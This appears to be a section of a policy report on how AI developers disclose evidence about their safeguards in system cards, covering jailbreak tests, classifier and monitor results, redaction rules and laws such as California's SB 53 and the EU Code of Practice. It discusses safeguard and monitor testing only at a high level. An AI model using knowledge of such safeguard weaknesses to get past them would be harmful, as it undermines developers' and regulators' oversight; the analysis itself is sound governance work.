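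Liability became a more realistic concern in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve such frameworks, notes that each violation can cost up to $1 million, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would matter little to the largest companies. A lawsuit after an attack could cost far more, and the claimants could quote the system card.

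Fear of liability does not seem to have been decisive, because claims about safeguards did not become consistently vaguer in 2026. Anthropic published fewer figures on its biological classifiers, but both Anthropic and OpenAI published many on cyber security. Anthropic also stated that it expected its cyber defences to withstand several days of expert attack, a claim that testers could check.

Publishing a measurement can also carry less legal risk than publishing a reassurance. If someone later finds a jailbreak, OpenAI's figure for how much of the test material its monitor caught will still be true, but its statement that "users cannot cause severe harm" through the pathways it considered might not be. Pass marks are riskier to publish, because a company that releases a model scoring below the mark it set has documented its own failure. Liability is therefore a plausible reason for omitting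 pass marks but a poor one for omitting the number of test items.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Fable 5 launched while outside testing was still under way, and GPT-5 launched with a jailbreak still unpatched, which also suggests time pressure.

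Lack of time can explain why a test is missing or unfinished, but not why a company leaves out the size of a test it has completed. A company short of time could also add the missing results after launch, but OpenAI's early updates to the Astra card left the main chapter on safeguards unchanged.

### Safeguards as a selling point

Companies also have a commercial reason to say more about safeguards. Business customers don't want to be associated with an attack, and a company that convinces officials its model is well protected may find it easier to release the next one. Safeguards can also be expensive, and a company that pays for them will want credit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI publicised its safeguards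 and said that its safety requirements slow down its releases.

If this incentive is strong, the companies that publish evidence about their safeguards should be the ones whose safeguards are good. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests in 2026 fit that pattern. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published measurements of their classifiers in 2025, resisted jailbreaks far better than models from Google and xAI, which had published none for their filters. But these are only four companies, and FAR.AI tested newer models than the 2025 documents describe. Publishing test results could also have prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their safeguards, which would produce the same pattern.

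A good headline figure is better advertising than a complete account. In its September post on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI advertised the model's higher refusal rate against cyber jailbreaks. It disclosed in the system card, but not in the post, that the test favoured Astra over earlier models.

Wan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the middling transparency scores of the five Frontier Model Forum members they rated, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They suggest large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to rank very high. This would also explain why most of the safeguard answers in the five cases are partial rather than absent.

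The three companies that score highest on the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may demand more documentation than ordinary users do. But much of the index concerns training data and computing power, so these scores don't show that business customers would also get better evidence on safeguards against using models to build weapons.

### Why cards may get worse

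One forecast is that system cards will get worse as models become more dangerous. Companies may test earlier versions of a model instead of the one they release. They may also base more of their safety arguments on research secrets that outsiders can't examine. If models cause harm sooner after release, critics will have less time to find mistakes in the cards.

The main worry is that companies will have stronger reasons to mislead as their models become more dangerous, which is when accurate disclosure is most useful. While models pose little risk, a company loses little by describing the risk accurately. Once the risk is high, an accurate card could lead a government to halt a project just when the company thinks it is about to overtake its rivals. It could also alarm foreign governments, the public and the company's own staff.

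Other changes could improve the cards. AI systems could repeat experiments and read far more test transcripts than people can. If governments take the cards seriously, companies may put more work into them, and rivals and independent researchers would have more reason to check them.

The record so far is mixed. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon contains safeguard tests that its 2025 documents lacked, and Anthropic reported on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in detail. But OpenAI didn't name the private organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards, although it had named outside testers for GPT-5. These changes came over little more than a year, too short a period to confirm or refute the forecast.

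Critics could also unintentionally make the problem worse. They can only criticise what they know about, so the company that discloses the most gives them the most material. Anthropic's admission that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations attracted critical coverage, while a company that has never said whether its own filters cover contractors avoids such coverage. If companies conclude that candour is punished, they may publish less, and readers learn more from even a poor card than from none. Critics could counter this by asking the other companies whether the same thing happened to them, and counting a refusal to answer against them.

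### What the frameworks and laws require

The companies' safety frameworks and the public rules differ in who gets the full account. The next table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's 2025 framework, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 53.

| Rule | What it requires on capabilities | What it requires on safeguards | Who receives or keeps the full account | Grounds for redacting what is public |
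|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluations and their results | Measures in place, "discussion of their effectiveness" and the remaining risk | Chief executive, board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, among others |
| OpenAI | Internal report on results; publication of evaluations in each tracked category | Internal report on efficacy and remaining risk; publication of "information about safeguards" | Internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership | "Intellectual property or safety", given as examples |
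| EU Code | Evaluation results | Measures, their limitations and why the remaining risk is acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office | Protecting the safeguards' effectiveness and "sensitive commercial information" |
| California | Published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Published account of how the developer applies mitigations, and of other steps taken under its framework | The developer, which must keep redacted material for five years | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws |

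Anthropic has the most detailed rules on redaction of the three companies. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Its May 2025 policy had promised only to publish key materials "with sensitive information removed". Anthropic published fewer measurements of its biological classifiers in the same period that it made these rules more detailed, and the rules help readers only if the unredacted report contains the figures they need.

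Outside reviewers who receive Anthropic's private report must judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything important to a disagreement. The review is required only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, or if the Trust asks for one. A model counts as highly capable when it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so a model could be dangerous in biology without triggering a review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this threshold a very high bar.

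Anthropic's policy is already an example of how a reporting duty can reveal a safeguard failure. It requires each risk report to discuss noteworthy cases in which the company departed, even temporarily, from its described safety practices. That duty arguably covered the contractors' conversations, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

OpenAI's framework separates internal evidence from public disclosure more sharply. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to release its capability and safeguards reports with each new model. The framework contains no such commitment, and in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* OpenAI commits only to publishing its "Preparedness findings". The system cards contain summaries. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

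One clause does require evidence comparing OpenAI's safeguards with a competitor's. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements under certain conditions. It must still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support the claim that they are.

In 2025, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. It announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 but rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the existing version.

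OpenAI (2026) announced in May that it had written a governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and that its older Preparedness Framework would continue to include practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI describes the new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under the California act. This suggests that California's penalty for companies that break their own frameworks applies to the newer document, and perhaps not to every promise in the older one.

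Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to internal judgement. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google must internally approve a model with critical capabilities before releasing it broadly. Google has also made a qualified commitment to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That commitment would not have given readers the test results for Deep Think's safeguards, because Google judged that it had mitigated the risk. frontierrisk found the governance section of the framework's April 2026 version thin, with limited accountability to outsiders.

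The EU Code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires much more information than system cards usually give. A developer must send the AI Office a model report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. These points cover the two questions that companies answer worst in public, which are what counts as a pass and what would change the conclusion.

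The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary need only describe the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. A signatory could therefore give officials a complete safeguards report and the public a few general paragraphs. The Code is also more exact about capabilities than about safeguards. METR quotes its requirement that companies define "measurable" levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, while its standard for safeguards is that they be appropriate and sufficiently robust under attack.

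California's law has a similar imbalance. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not separately require it to publish the results of safeguard tests. A developer could count these tests as part of its risk assessment, or it could describe its safeguards only as "other steps" taken under its framework. If it redacts anything, it must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can.

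New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have shaped any of the releases compared here. After amendments in early 2026, it largely follows the California law and requires a published framework and a report for each new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, among other things. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

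### Whether the rules cause the gap

Companies under the same rules have published different evidence, which suggests that the rules alone do not determine what companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the EU Code in the summer of 2025. OpenAI published safeguard tests with GPT-5 that August, but Google published none with Deep Think or, in November, with Gemini 3 Pro. Differences in the companies' own thresholds explain only part of this, since Google thought Deep Think might have reached a critical level.

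Reporting also varies within a company. In 2026, Anthropic gave detailed results for its cyber safeguards but few for its biological ones. Its policy and California's SB 53 applied to both, so the rules can't have caused this difference, although they allowed it. Anthropic's fullest public account of its biological safeguards dates from May 2025, before SB 53 took effect and the companies signed the Code.

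The Code may nevertheless have influenced Google. The Code's main document is called a "Safety and Security Model Report", and Google gave Argon's 217-page document a very similar title. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026, two months before Google published that document. But Google gave other reasons for the longer report and had also found that the model might be approaching critical levels, so the timing alone doesn't show that the law caused the change.

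Meta's case is just as ambiguous. It refused to sign the Code in 2025, yet its April 2026 report on Muse Spark said far more about severe risks than its Llama 4 card had a year earlier. The Code can't easily explain this change, although California's law had taken effect by then.

Wan and colleagues found that, among 13 developers, signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than non-signatories. Most of the difference came from matters such as usage policies, and the companies that signed may have been more open to begin with.

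The rules have a more direct effect on the missing pass marks. Stelling and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then set a measurable level of danger and the level of protection that must accompany it. When they assessed the twelve frameworks, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would accept. A company that hasn't defined this has trouble justifying any particular block rate as good enough.

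Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54 per cent. Companies could therefore make much firmer commitments without inventing new methods. The laws could also require results for safeguards, using the same wording they already use for risk assessments.
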